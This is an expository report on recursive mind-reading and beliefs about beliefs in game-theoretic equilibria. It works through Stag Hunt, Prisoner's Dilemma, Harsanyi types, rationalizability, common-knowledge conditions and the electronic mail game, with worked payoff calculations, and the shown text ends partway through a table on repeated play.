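# Recursive mind-reading in strategic equilibria among people and AI agents

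## What is recursive mind-reading, and how are its levels counted?

Recursive mind-reading is reasoning about what other people believe about one another's beliefs. Psychologists study it as part of social intelligence, and game theorists need it to explain choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. AI researchers are also interested in it because artificial agents increasingly deal with people and with each other.

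Most instances of recursive mind-reading are ordinary. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white gown. She glares at him, and he gathers from this that she knows he was at fault. This is level 1, because he attributes one piece of knowledge to her. He then says aloud that it was his fault. The guest learns nothing new about the gravy, but the waiter can now count on her knowing that he knows he was at fault, which is level 2. If the guest follows his reasoning, she reaches level 3, where he knows that she knows that he knows. The example helps to explain why people announce facts that everyone present already knows.

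The count includes only the thoughts and knowledge that the reasoner attributes to someone, so it excludes the reasoner's own thinking. The waiter's knowledge of his own fault does count at level 2, because there it is part of what he thinks the guest knows.

### Beliefs, knowledge and common knowledge

A belief is anything a person takes to be true, firmly or tentatively, and unlike knowledge it may be false. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* (2017) gives the example of a child who hides a toy and lays false tracks. Children begin to choose such tricks at around four, and the choice makes sense only to a child who understands that the seeker will think the toy is where the tracks lead. Attributing that belief to the seeker is level 1 mind-reading. Mind-reading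 becomes recursive at level 2, where one attributed mental state contains another.

A higher-order belief is a belief about someone's belief, at any depth of nesting. Deeper nesting does not make a belief more accurate. In an example from *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, you wave to a friend in the street who does not wave back because they have not seen you. You might instead conclude that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you. An explanation that requires even more mind-reading, and is even further from the truth, is that the friend followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you.

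Two more terms describe what a group knows. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. Suppose every student in a class arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. That is mutual knowledge, even if each student thinks that she alone knows. If one of them then mentions it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

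Let K¹(A) mean "everyone knows A", K²(A) mean "everyone knows K¹(A)", and in general Kⁿ(A) mean "everyone knows Kⁿ⁻¹(A)". Kⁿ(A) is called mutual knowledge of A at order n, and A is common knowledge if Kⁿ(A) holds for every n ≥ 1. Each order implies the lower ones because people can only know what is true, so if everyone knows K¹(A), then K¹(A) holds. A lower order doesn't imply a higher one. The silent students, for example, have mutual knowledge at order 1 but may lack it at order 2.

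Some writers use the term more loosely. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposes cooperation as a research field for AI, requires only that the series run to a sufficiently high level, because an infinite series is probably too strong a condition for human beings. This report uses the strict definition from here on, to keep "mutual knowledge at order 3" distinct from "common knowledge".

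### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is a situation in which the outcome for each participant depends on everyone's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game by listing the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes the resulting outcome. A strategy is a player's plan for the whole game. When everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is either a single action or a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action.

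Players usually have to choose without being sure what the others will do. Game theorists call a player's probabilities over another player's actions a conjecture. A player can use a conjecture to calculate each action's expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

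Two small games, with payoffs taken from Dafoe and colleagues, show how much or how little beliefs can matter. In the Stag Hunt, Ann and Bob can catch a stag only if they hunt together, but either can hunt hares alone. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| Stag Hunt | Bob: Stag | Bob: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Stag** | 1, 1 | -1.2, 0 |
| **Ann: Hare** | 0, -1.2 | 0, 0 |

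If Bob hunts stag, Ann does best to hunt stag (1 against 0). If he hunts hare, she does best to hunt hare (0 against -1.2). The same holds for Bob, so the game has two equilibria in plain actions: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Both players prefer the first, yet it is the riskier one. Let p be the probability that Ann gives to Bob's hunting stag. Her expected payoff from Stag is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1.2), or 2.2p − 1.2, and her payoff from Hare is 0 whatever he does. Stag is therefore her best response only if p exceeds 1.2/2.2, or 6/11, which is about 55 per cent. If she thinks his choice is an even bet, she should hunt hare. (At exactly 6/11 she is indifferent, and there is a third equilibrium in which each player hunts stag with that probability.)

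Bob faces the same calculation as Ann, so if she takes him to be rational, she should expect him to hunt stag only if she thinks he assigns a probability of at least 6/11 to her hunting stag. Her belief about his belief is a level 1 attribution. But what he expects of her depends on what he thinks she expects of him. When Ann considers that too, she is reasoning at level 2, and the payoffs do not determine the level at which she should stop.

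The Prisoner's Dilemma looks similar on paper and behaves quite differently.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Bob: Cooperate | Bob: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Cooperate** | 1, 1 | -0.5, 1.5 |
| **Ann: Defect** | 1.5, -0.5 | 0, 0 |

Let q be the probability Ann assigns to Bob cooperating. Her expected payoff is 1.5q if she defects and 1.5q − 0.5 if she cooperates, so defecting is better by half a point whatever q is. Ann can find her best response without knowing anything about Bob's mind, or even whether he has one. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. In a single round with these payoffs, understanding the other player cannot change this. It can matter when the same players meet repeatedly, because what Ann does in one round may change what Bob expects and does in later ones.

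Dafoe and colleagues call recursive mind-reading a critical skill in socially complex environments because behaviour and beliefs must be consistent in a strategic equilibrium, and one agent's beliefs may be about another's beliefs about the first. An agent can seldom infer a player's strategy from past behaviour alone, since most games allow far too many strategies and players may have reason to disguise their own. It often does better to understand what produces the behaviour, including any nested beliefs.

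### Counting the levels

Researchers disagree on where to start counting. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady and colleagues (2015) leave out the reasoner's own mental state, so they count two levels in "I think that you believe that he knows". They note that most research on children does the same, whereas most studies of adults also count the reasoner's own thought, which would give three.

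Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at Oxford, follows the second practice and counts "orders of intentionality". *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Its example of the fifth order is "I believe that you think that I imagine that you want me to believe". This sentence has five mental verbs, but the first belongs to the speaker, so it is at level 4.

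Game theory adds a third scale, which counts steps of strategic reasoning rather than verbs. A level-k player chooses a best response to level-(k−1) players, and a level-0 player does not reason strategically at all. Suppose a level-0 hunter goes after hare out of habit. A level-1 Ann expects Bob to hunt hare and responds to that, but she attributes no belief to him. A level-2 Ann takes Bob to be a level-1 player, so she attributes one belief to him, that she will hunt hare out of habit. A level-3 Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob will hunt hare. A level-k player, for k of 1 or more, attributes k − 1 nested beliefs.

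We can use that last sentence about Ann and Bob to compare all the scales, including the orders of mutual knowledge if we replace "believes" with "knows" for those.

| Convention | What it counts | "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob will hunt hare" | Conversion to levels of mind-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of mind-reading, as in O'Grady and colleagues | Nested mental states, without the reasoner's own | 2 | None needed |
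| Order of intentionality, as in Dunbar and Street and colleagues | Nested mental states, with the reasoner's own | 3 | Subtract 1 |
| Level-k player | Steps of best response above a player who does not reason strategically | k = 3 | Subtract 1 |
| Order of mutual knowledge | Repetitions of "everyone knows that" | 3 | Subtract 1 |

From here on "level", standing alone, always follows the first row, and "level-k" always has its hyphen.

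A difference of one in how levels are counted can make a single finding look like two. O'Grady and colleagues report that in earlier studies adults' performance dropped markedly after four levels. Street and colleagues cite some of the same studies for the statement that most adults reach at least the fifth order, which is the same point on the scale. Similarly, the "first-level" tasks that O'Grady and colleagues say children pass at around four correspond to the "second-order" inferences that Street and colleagues say children master at four or five. O'Grady and colleagues themselves report seven levels for adults, which would be an eighth order in Dunbar's terms, though later and stricter tests cast doubt on that result.

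Even specialists need some care when converting between scales. Street and colleagues match orders 0 to 4 of another test with their own orders 2 to 5, although the first range has five values and the second has four. The ranges match if order 0, which involves no one else's mind, is excluded.

On any of these scales, the level is the depth of a single chain. "Ann thinks that Bob is hungry and that Carol wants to leave" mentions two other minds but contains two separate attributions at level 1. For level 2, Ann would have to think that Bob thinks Carol wants to leave. O'Grady and colleagues found that some questions in an established test strung together several shallow attributions but were treated as deep ones.

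### What is required, what is possible and what happens

Even when the scales are aligned, a number of levels can describe three different things: what an equilibrium requires of the players' beliefs, how deep a chain a person can work out, or what a player actually does when choosing.

The definition of Nash equilibrium covers players' strategies and payoffs but not how the players arrived at those strategies. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the necessary fit between strategies can be implicit. Their example is tit-for-tat, which begins a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A game theorist might choose it after long thought about how opponents will respond, but it might also evolve among agents that do not think at all. Equilibrium may also require little of players who do have beliefs. In a two-player game, it can be proved that rational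 players with correct beliefs about each other's choices are in equilibrium, even without any common knowledge.

To measure how deep a chain a person can work out, researchers use tests with right and wrong answers, usually questions about the characters in a story. These tests tend to give people favourable conditions. O'Grady and colleagues let participants replay the film of a story as often as they liked before the questions began, and then replay the two possible answers to each question. A good score under those conditions shows what people can do when asked to try. It is weaker evidence of how they reason when they make a quick decision among other people and nobody has asked them the question.

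Street and colleagues draw the same distinction between competence and performance, and cite evidence that people do not use higher-order theory of mind reliably in every social setting. For instance, autistic people often succeed on structured tests that prompt them directly but find it hard to apply the same reasoning spontaneously. People may also seldom need higher-order theory of mind. *Human and nonhuman norms* treats nested reasoning as one way a population could first settle which side of the road to drive on, but cautions that this may rarely happen because such reasoning seems demanding even for adults.

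A player's depth of reasoning has to be inferred from choices, which can be poor evidence of it. In the Stag Hunt above, the best response to Hare is Hare, so if the level-0 player hunts hare from habit, players at every higher level hunt hare too. The same happens if the level-0 player tosses a coin, because a 1/2 chance that the other player hunts stag is below the 6/11 needed to make Stag the better choice. An observer who sees Ann hunt hare therefore cannot tell whether she is a level-0 or a level-3 player.

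## How do beliefs about beliefs enter a strategic equilibrium?

In the Stag Hunt, Ann should hunt stag only if she thinks it at least 6/11 likely that Bob will, and the same threshold applies to him. Suppose she is sure that he is rational, meaning that he chooses a best response to his own conjecture about her. Then, ignoring exact ties, her probability that he hunts stag equals her probability that he thinks it at least 6/11 likely that she will. If she is also sure that Bob takes her to be rational, the argument repeats with the same threshold. At level 2, she should therefore hunt stag only if she thinks it at least 6/11 likely that he thinks it at least 6/11 likely that she thinks it at least 6/11 likely that he will hunt stag.

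Ann could believe that Bob will hunt stag because he believes she will, because he believes she believes he will, and so on. At each level the players do best given what they expect, so the beliefs are consistent with one another. The same chain of beliefs about hunting hare is just as consistent, so recursion alone does not determine which equilibrium the players reach, however many levels they can follow.

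Something else has to determine which equilibrium the players choose. Dafoe and colleagues suggest communication. If Ann says "stag" and Bob believes her, his best response is to hunt stag, which gives her a reason to do what she said. A convention, or an option that stands out, can have a similar effect.

### Types

So far Ann and Bob have known each other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied games in which they do not. Ann's choice then depends on what she expects Bob's payoffs to be, which Harsanyi called her first-order expectation. It also depends on what she thinks Bob expects her payoffs to be (her second-order expectation), on what she thinks he thinks she expects his payoffs to be (her third), and so on without end. A payoff represents what a player wants, so a first-order expectation already attributes one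 mental state to Bob, and Harsanyi's orders match the levels of mind-reading.

Each of these expectations is a probability distribution, and from the second order upwards it is a distribution over other distributions. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. With ten players, each must form 9 first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones. Harsanyi thought this infinite regress was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

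Harsanyi treated missing information as the result of a lottery. Before play begins, chance assigns each player a type, which determines both what the player wants and what the player believes about the other's type. Everyone knows the odds of the lottery, but each player learns only their own type. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Of the four chance events that precede the game, two determine the firms' costs and financial resources, and two determine how much each firm learns about its rival.

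A version of the Stag Hunt with two types per player shows how much this device can hold. A keen hunter has the payoffs used so far. A wary hunter so dislikes hunting stag that hare is better for him or her whatever the other does. The lottery gives each pair of types these probabilities:

| | Bob keen | Bob wary |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keen** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Ann wary** | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If Ann is keen, the pair must come from the top row, which has a total probability of 0.7, so she believes Bob is keen with probability 0.6/0.7, or 6/7. If she is wary, she believes this with probability 0.1/0.3, or 1/3. The table is symmetrical, so the same figures apply to Bob's beliefs about Ann. A keen Ann therefore believes there is a 6/7 chance that Bob is keen and assigns probability 6/7 to her being keen, and a 1/7 chance that he is wary and assigns it only 1/3. Her beliefs at level 3, level 30 and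 beyond follow from the same four numbers in the table, so they don't have to be specified separately.

The table also determines what the players can do in equilibrium. If keen hunters hunt stag and wary ones hunt hare, a keen Ann expects Bob to hunt stag with probability 6/7. That is well above 6/11, so she should hunt stag, and so should a keen Bob. Everyone hunting hare is also an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the probabilities were 0.3 for two keen hunters, 0.3 for each mixed pair and 0.1 for two wary ones. A keen Ann would then give Bob only an even chance of being keen, so she should hunt hare even if she were certain that a keen Bob would hunt stag. Three times in ten, two keen hunters would meet and both hunt hare, though both would rather have hunted stag together.

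Harsanyi proposed replacing the endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs with types, which might leave something out. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, formally modeled the hierarchies and showed that this model leads back to a game of Harsanyi's kind. They also showed that a game with finitely many possible states can approximate any such game.

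A player need not have infinitely many thoughts. A keen Ann who knows that six in seven keen hunters meet another keen hunter, and that keen hunters hunt stag, can choose without considering Bob's beliefs. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, observes that the standard framework models players *as if* they had an infinite depth of reasoning, and generalises Harsanyi's types.

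### What belief in rationality implies by itself

*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) and *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) independently identified the strategies players can choose if we know only that they are rational, that they believe this of each other, that they believe the other believes it, and so on. These strategies are called rationalizable. A player can justify each of them by an endless chain of conjectures in which every expected action is a best response to the next conjecture.

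In many games, the quickest way to find these strategies is to delete the strictly dominated ones. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and a rational player never chooses a strictly dominated strategy. Deleting one strategy can make another strictly dominated, as in this game, where Ann picks the row and her payoff is listed first.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Centre | Bob: Right |
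|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Middle** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

At first Ann can rule out nothing for herself, because Top is best against Left, Middle against Centre, and Bottom against Right. Bob can rule out Right, and the rest follows from that. (Both players know the payoffs, and each can rely on the other's knowing them.)

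| Round | Deleted | Reason | What the deletion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob's Right | Centre pays him more in every row | Bob is rational |
| 2 | Ann's Bottom | Middle pays her 2 instead of 1 against both Left and Centre | Ann is rational and believes Bob is rational |
| 3 | Bob's Left | Centre pays him 1 more against both Top and Middle | Bob is rational, believes Ann is, and believes she believes he is |
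| 4 | Ann's Top | Middle pays her 2 instead of 0 against Centre | Ann is rational, believes Bob is, believes he believes she is, and believes he believes she believes he is |

Only Middle and Centre remain, and they form the game's one equilibrium. A player's order of rationality is the number of statements in this sequence ("I am rational", "I believe the other player is rational", and so on) that the player's choices fit. Ann needs order 4 to rule out Top, but only level 2 mind-reading, since the deepest belief she uses is that Bob believes that she believes he will avoid Right. As with hare in the Stag Hunt, she might also choose Middle without any of this reasoning, simply because she expects Bob to pick Centre from habit.

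In two-player games, repeated deletion leaves exactly the rationalizable strategies if we also delete any strategy dominated by a mixture of others. With more players, it can also leave strategies that aren't rationalizable, because Bernheim's definition rules out beliefs that opponents' choices are correlated. Asheim and Dufwenberg note that a rationalizable strategy may still be weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Pearce proposed a stronger version of rationalizability for players known to be cautious as well as rational.

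Deletion does not reduce most games to a single outcome. In the Stag Hunt it removes nothing, because each action is a best response to itself. Ann can hunt stag because she holds the all-stag chain of beliefs, while Bob hunts hare because he holds the all-hare chain. Both are rational, and each can believe in the other's rationality at every level, yet Ann gets -1.2 because her conjecture about Bob is false. Belief in his rationality, at any depth, is not enough to correct her conjecture.

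Bernheim's example has only one equilibrium, but rational players may not play it. Each player has four strategies, and in equilibrium both choose their second. But player A can justify his first strategy by expecting B to choose his third. B would choose his third if he expected A's third, A would choose his third if he expected B's first, and B would choose his first if he expected A's first. This chain of beliefs returns to its starting point and can repeat forever, so the first and third strategies are rationalizable for both players. Bernheim remarks that players who kept trying to outguess each other this way, and were equally good at it, would average a payoff of 3.5 each, compared with 3 in equilibrium.

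He concluded that Nash equilibrium, which rationality alone does not require, is a hypothesis about what people expect, and that this hypothesis is implausible in some games.

### What two players must know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) show that equilibrium between two players requires much less than common knowledge of their strategies. Many game theorists used to think that the strategies had to be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger list more than a dozen works that link equilibrium to common knowledge, including two of their own.

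They begin with a simple case. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each is choosing a best response to the others' actual choices. The players don't need to know what anyone else knows. In one of their examples, two players earn 2 each if both choose their first action, 1 each if both choose their second and nothing if they differ. Each knows that the other will choose the second action. But one player thinks there is an even chance that her partner considers her two actions equally likely. In that case his choice would be a mistake, because the second action would give him an expected payoff of 1/2 and the first would give him 1. The two players are still in equilibrium, because each knows the other's action and is choosing the best response to it, whatever she believes about his reasoning.

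Requiring players to know exactly what others will do is a strong assumption, so the main theorem uses their conjectures about each other's actions instead. In a two-player game, if there is mutual knowledge of both payoff functions, both players' rationality and both conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Here, knowing something means assigning it probability 1. A mixed strategy in this equilibrium describes one player's uncertainty about the other, who has picked a definite action rather than randomizing.

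The proof starts with the actions Bob thinks Ann might choose, meaning those to which his conjecture gives a positive probability. Bob knows Ann's payoffs, her conjecture about him, and that she is rational, so he gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses to her conjecture. By the same argument, every action that Ann thinks Bob might choose is a best response to his conjecture about her. The two conjectures are therefore a Nash equilibrium by definition.

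The Stag Hunt shows how tightly knowledge of each other's conjectures restricts what players can believe. Suppose Ann gives a 70 per cent chance to Bob's hunting stag, and Bob knows it. Since 0.7 is above 6/11, he knows that she will hunt stag, so his own conjecture is 100 per cent. If Ann knows his conjecture, she knows he will hunt stag, which contradicts her figure of 70 per cent. Only three pairs of conjectures avoid such a contradiction: both players are certain of stag, both are certain of hare, or both give stag a probability of exactly 6/11. These are the game's three equilibria. In the third, both players are indifferent, so Ann may hunt stag while Bob hunts hare, in which case their actions are not in equilibrium even though their conjectures are.

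All the mind-reading in this theorem is at level 1, since Bob has to know exactly what Ann believes about him but not what she believes about his beliefs. As an example of how someone could know this, Aumann and Brandenburger describe a woman buying a car who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. She knows his conjecture about her, though he may not know that she knows. They say they "don't want to make too much of it", and they are right, because strangers in a new situation seldom have anything like those statistics.

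### Why a third player makes a difference

When Carol joins the game, mutual knowledge of the conjectures is no longer enough. One reason is that Ann and Bob may have different conjectures about her, and no single strategy for Carol can represent both. Bernheim had already described how a third player makes this kind of disagreement possible. In a three-player game with two equilibria, a player may think that one opponent expects the first equilibrium and the other expects the second, and the player's best response to that may belong to neither equilibrium.

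Agreement doesn't solve the problem, though. In another of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players, here called Ann and Bob, each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. Carol, whose choice doesn't affect their payoffs, can take either a bet that pays 3 on a match and nothing otherwise, or a sure 2. In equilibrium, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails with equal probability, independently of one another, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Carol takes the sure 2.

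But suppose Carol has information that makes a match three times as likely as a mismatch. The bet is now worth 3 × 3/4, or 2.25, and she takes it. All three conjectures are mutual knowledge, everyone's rationality is common knowledge, and any two players agree about the third. Carol and Bob, for instance, both think that Ann is equally likely to show heads or tails. Yet "even chances, even chances, bet" is not an equilibrium, because an equilibrium treats the players' strategies as independent and Carol believes that Ann's and Bob's are linked. This can't happen with two players, since each has only one opponent to think about. With three, the example can be extended so that the conjectures are mutual knowledge at any finite order and still don't form an equilibrium.

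The theorem for three or more players therefore adds two conditions. The players must have a common prior, which means that any differences between their probabilities come only from differences in their information, as though they had all started from the same odds and then learned different things. And the conjectures must be common knowledge. If there is also mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality, then all the other players share the same conjecture about each player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. (Strictly, the prior must give some positive probability to all this being the case.)

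Together, the two added conditions make the players' actions independent of one another. If Carol's conjecture about Ann and Bob is common knowledge, it must be the same whichever action she takes. The common prior then makes her action independent of theirs. The same is true of every player, and the common prior also ensures that the others share a single conjecture about each one. Without a common prior, the argument fails even when the conjectures are common knowledge, because Carol can still believe that the coins are linked while Ann and Bob openly disagree.

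Common knowledge therefore serves only to ensure that the conjectures agree and are independent. Aumann and Brandenburger note that if one assumes both conditions, mutual knowledge of the conjectures is again sufficient for any number of players. They attach little importance to this version because they doubt that independence is a reasonable starting assumption.

Aumann had written in 1987 that common knowledge "underlies all of game theory". In the 1995 paper he and Brandenburger withdrew the claim.

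### Equilibrium without recursive reasoning

These theorems give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for equilibrium, and players can also reach one by accident. So a fit between beliefs and behaviour in an equilibrium does not prove that the players reasoned about each other's beliefs to get there. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, warn more generally that formal analysis may reveal limits in the intuitive stories about players' beliefs that theorists often use to justify a solution.

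Players can reach an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt without any beliefs about each other. In one version, hunters from a large population meet in random pairs. Each always hunts the same animal, except that now and then one of them copies whoever has been doing better. If a share x of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 2.2x − 1.2 on average and a hare hunter earns 0. Stag hunting therefore spreads if x is above 6/11 and dies out if x is below it. This is the same threshold as in Ann's reasoning, but here it applies to the actual share of stag hunters, and no hunter has a conjecture about anybody. A population that starts with 60 per cent stag hunters ends up all stag, while one that starts with 50 per cent ends up all hare. Someone who saw only the final state could still describe it perfectly well with a chain of beliefs a hundred levels deep.

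In real cases, too, people can coordinate without deliberate reasoning. Dafoe and colleagues mention sports teams that learn through long training to coordinate by intuition, and drivers who settled on one side of the road before any law required it.

Bernheim was sceptical that repetition would lead players to equilibrium. If players do not realise that they are repeating a game, he argued, no meaningful process moves them towards equilibrium. If they do realise it, the whole series is a new and larger game, and an equilibrium of that game need not consist of equilibria of the single rounds. This is a good objection to the claim that *rational* players must converge, but it does not apply to the copying hunters, who converge because they follow a rule about whom to imitate. Which outcomes such a rule can reach depends on the rule, the game and where the population starts.

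Because a type contains beliefs at every level, models with types can also give the mistaken impression that players must reason through all those levels themselves. Aumann and Brandenburger compare their framework to a computer's operating system, which organises things without prescribing what anyone does. The framework lets an analyst state what each player does and believes, and they see no clear need for the players to think about it.

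### When play is new or information is private

Recursive reasoning is more useful where experience cannot help. In the population that has settled on hare, a lone hunter who tries stag loses 1.2 and soon gives it up. Copying will therefore never take the group past the 6/11 threshold, although everyone would be better off beyond it. Someone has to see that the better equilibrium exists and that the others would hunt stag if they expected enough others to do so. Dafoe and colleagues argue more generally that moving to a cooperative equilibrium often takes more understanding than sustaining one, because past experience gives no evidence that the new arrangement is beneficial or robust. An agent that can reason about how others would respond can make larger changes in strategy, but it risks misjudging them.

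Private information creates a similar need, though sometimes a shallow inference is enough. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing a problem to work on. Ann is happy with either problem as long as Bob works on it with her, while Bob prefers one of them whatever she does. If Ann doesn't know this, she may pick the wrong one, leaving both worse off. Once she knows what Bob wants, she needs only level 1 reasoning to predict his choice and join him.

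Suppose that the two hunters, Ann and Bob, are both keen and each knows the other is keen, but Ann is not sure that Bob knows this about her. If he takes her for a wary hunter, he will expect her to hunt hare and will hunt hare himself. So if she thinks there is more than a 5/11 chance that he has misjudged her, she should hunt hare too. In that case, reasoning only at level 1 would lead her to the wrong choice even though she is right about what Bob wants, because it leaves out what he believes about her. The same kind of doubt can arise one level higher, about whether Bob knows that she knows, and in the electronic mail game it can arise at any level.

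## Can one more level of shared knowledge change whether agents cooperate?

In theory, one more level of shared knowledge can let players coordinate on an outcome they all want, or it can end cooperation that would otherwise have survived.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells an old puzzle in which one more order of shared knowledge changes what people can work out. Two children in a group, Ann and Bob, have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether any child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Every child already knows from looking that someone is muddy, but Ann sees mud only on Bob, so until the announcement she could not be sure that Bob knew it too. When he says no to the first question, she realises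 that he must see another muddy forehead, which can only be hers. Bob reasons the same way, and at the second question both say yes. Before the father spoke, the children had mutual knowledge at order 1 that someone was muddy, and they needed order 2. With k muddy children, they start at order k − 1 and need order k. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

Some tasks require more than any finite number of levels of shared knowledge. In the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978, two generals on separate hilltops will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. The first general sends "attack at dawn". He doesn't know whether the message arrived, so the second general sends back a confirmation, but now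 the second doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some plan works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if the message did not arrive. The plan would then work with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. The number cannot be zero either, because then the second general has not heard of the attack. Generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message adds at most one order of knowledge.

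### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that the problem can remain even for players who maximise their expected payoff and so would accept a small risk.

His players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. The argument also works in the Stag Hunt. The version here is close to the one Morris and Shin (1996) give for the generals in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. Suppose there is a stag in the forest on 80 per cent of days. On the other days, anyone who hunts stag loses 1.2, whatever the other player does. Only Ann knows which kind of day it is. If there is a stag, her computer sends a message to Bob's, which automatically replies. Her computer confirms the reply, Bob's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a probability e of getting lost, and the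 exchange ends when one does. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses what to hunt.

If e is 0.01, the computers send a hundred messages on average. Each message that arrives adds a level to the players' mutual knowledge that there is a stag, but neither player ever hunts it.

| Player | Messages sent by own computer | What may have happened | Probability of the first possibility | Best response |
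|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | There is no stag | 1 | Hare |
| Bob | 0 | There is no stag, or Ann's first message got lost | 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8e), about 0.96 | Hare |
| Ann | 1 | Her message got lost, or Bob's reply did | 1/(2 − e), about 0.503 | Hare |
| Bob | 1 | His reply got lost, or Ann's second message did | 1/(2 − e), about 0.503 | Hare |

In the third row, Ann has sent a message and received no reply. Her message gets lost with probability e, and it arrives but the reply gets lost with probability (1 − e)e. Given that she received no reply, the probability that her message got lost is e/(e + (1 − e)e), or 1/(2 − e), which is above one half for any e above zero. If her message got lost, Bob received nothing, and by the second row he hunts hare. Even if he were certain to hunt stag when her message arrived, Ann's expected payoff from hunting stag would be about 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 1.2,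 or −0.11, so she does better with hare.

The same reasoning applies at every count. Suppose both players hunt hare whenever their own computer has sent fewer than t messages. If Ann's has sent t, then Bob's has sent t − 1 with probability 1/(2 − e), which is more than half, and t otherwise. He hunts hare at t − 1, so she hunts hare too. If Bob's has sent t, then Ann's has sent t with probability 1/(2 − e) and t + 1 otherwise. She hunts hare at t, so he does too, and the same reasoning then applies at t + 1.

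The induction works only if the loss from hunting alone is large enough. If catching the stag together gains g and hunting it alone loses l, Ann chooses hare in the third row whenever l is greater than g(1 − e). This holds for every e above zero if l is at least as large as g. If hunting alone lost only 0.8, the induction would fail in that row, because Ann would hunt the stag even with a chance of just under one half that her partner did too. The second row also requires reliable messages, and it is enough for e to be smaller than the share of days without a stag.

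If no message could get lost, the presence of a stag would be common knowledge, and there would be an equilibrium in which both players hunted it whenever it was there. A loss rate of one in a million removes that equilibrium.

Both players would gain from committing to a plan in advance. Ann could promise to hunt stag whenever there was one, and Bob could promise to do so whenever he received at least one message. They would then catch a stag on 79.2 per cent of days, and Ann would hunt stag alone on 0.8 per cent. The plan is not an equilibrium because Ann would rather break it when she gets no reply. Morris and Shin conclude that approximate coordination is fairly easy for agents who follow the rules they are given, such as processors in a computer network, and harder for agents who act in their own interests.

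The players would also do better with less communication. If Bob's computer never replies, Ann believes with 99 per cent probability that he received her message, so she hunts stag, and Bob does too when the message arrives. Ann never knows that Bob knows about the stag, so their mutual knowledge never gets beyond order 1, but they hunt together on 99 per cent of the days when there is a stag. If the computers exchange confirmations, the players may reach order 100 but never hunt stag together. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) likewise finds that players can coordinate even when they have at most mutual knowledge, provided a mediator informs both of them in the same way and messages seldom fail.

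The failure also occurs outside this odd system of automatic replies. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that it persists with more realistic timing and with more than two players. Morris and Shin also cite work by Carlsson and van Damme in which two players each get a slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs, with the same consequences.

### How more knowledge can end cooperation

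In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, players may cooperate only while their knowledge is incomplete. Suppose Ann and Bob play three rounds with the payoffs given earlier, and each wants to maximize their own total. They can reason by backward induction, working out the last round first and then moving back.

| Round | Why each player defects | Mutual knowledge of the game's length | Mutual knowledge of rationality |
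|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Defecting pays half a point more, and nothing follows | Order 1 | None, though both must be rational |
| 2 | The other will defect in round 3 whatever happens now | Order 2 | Order 1 |
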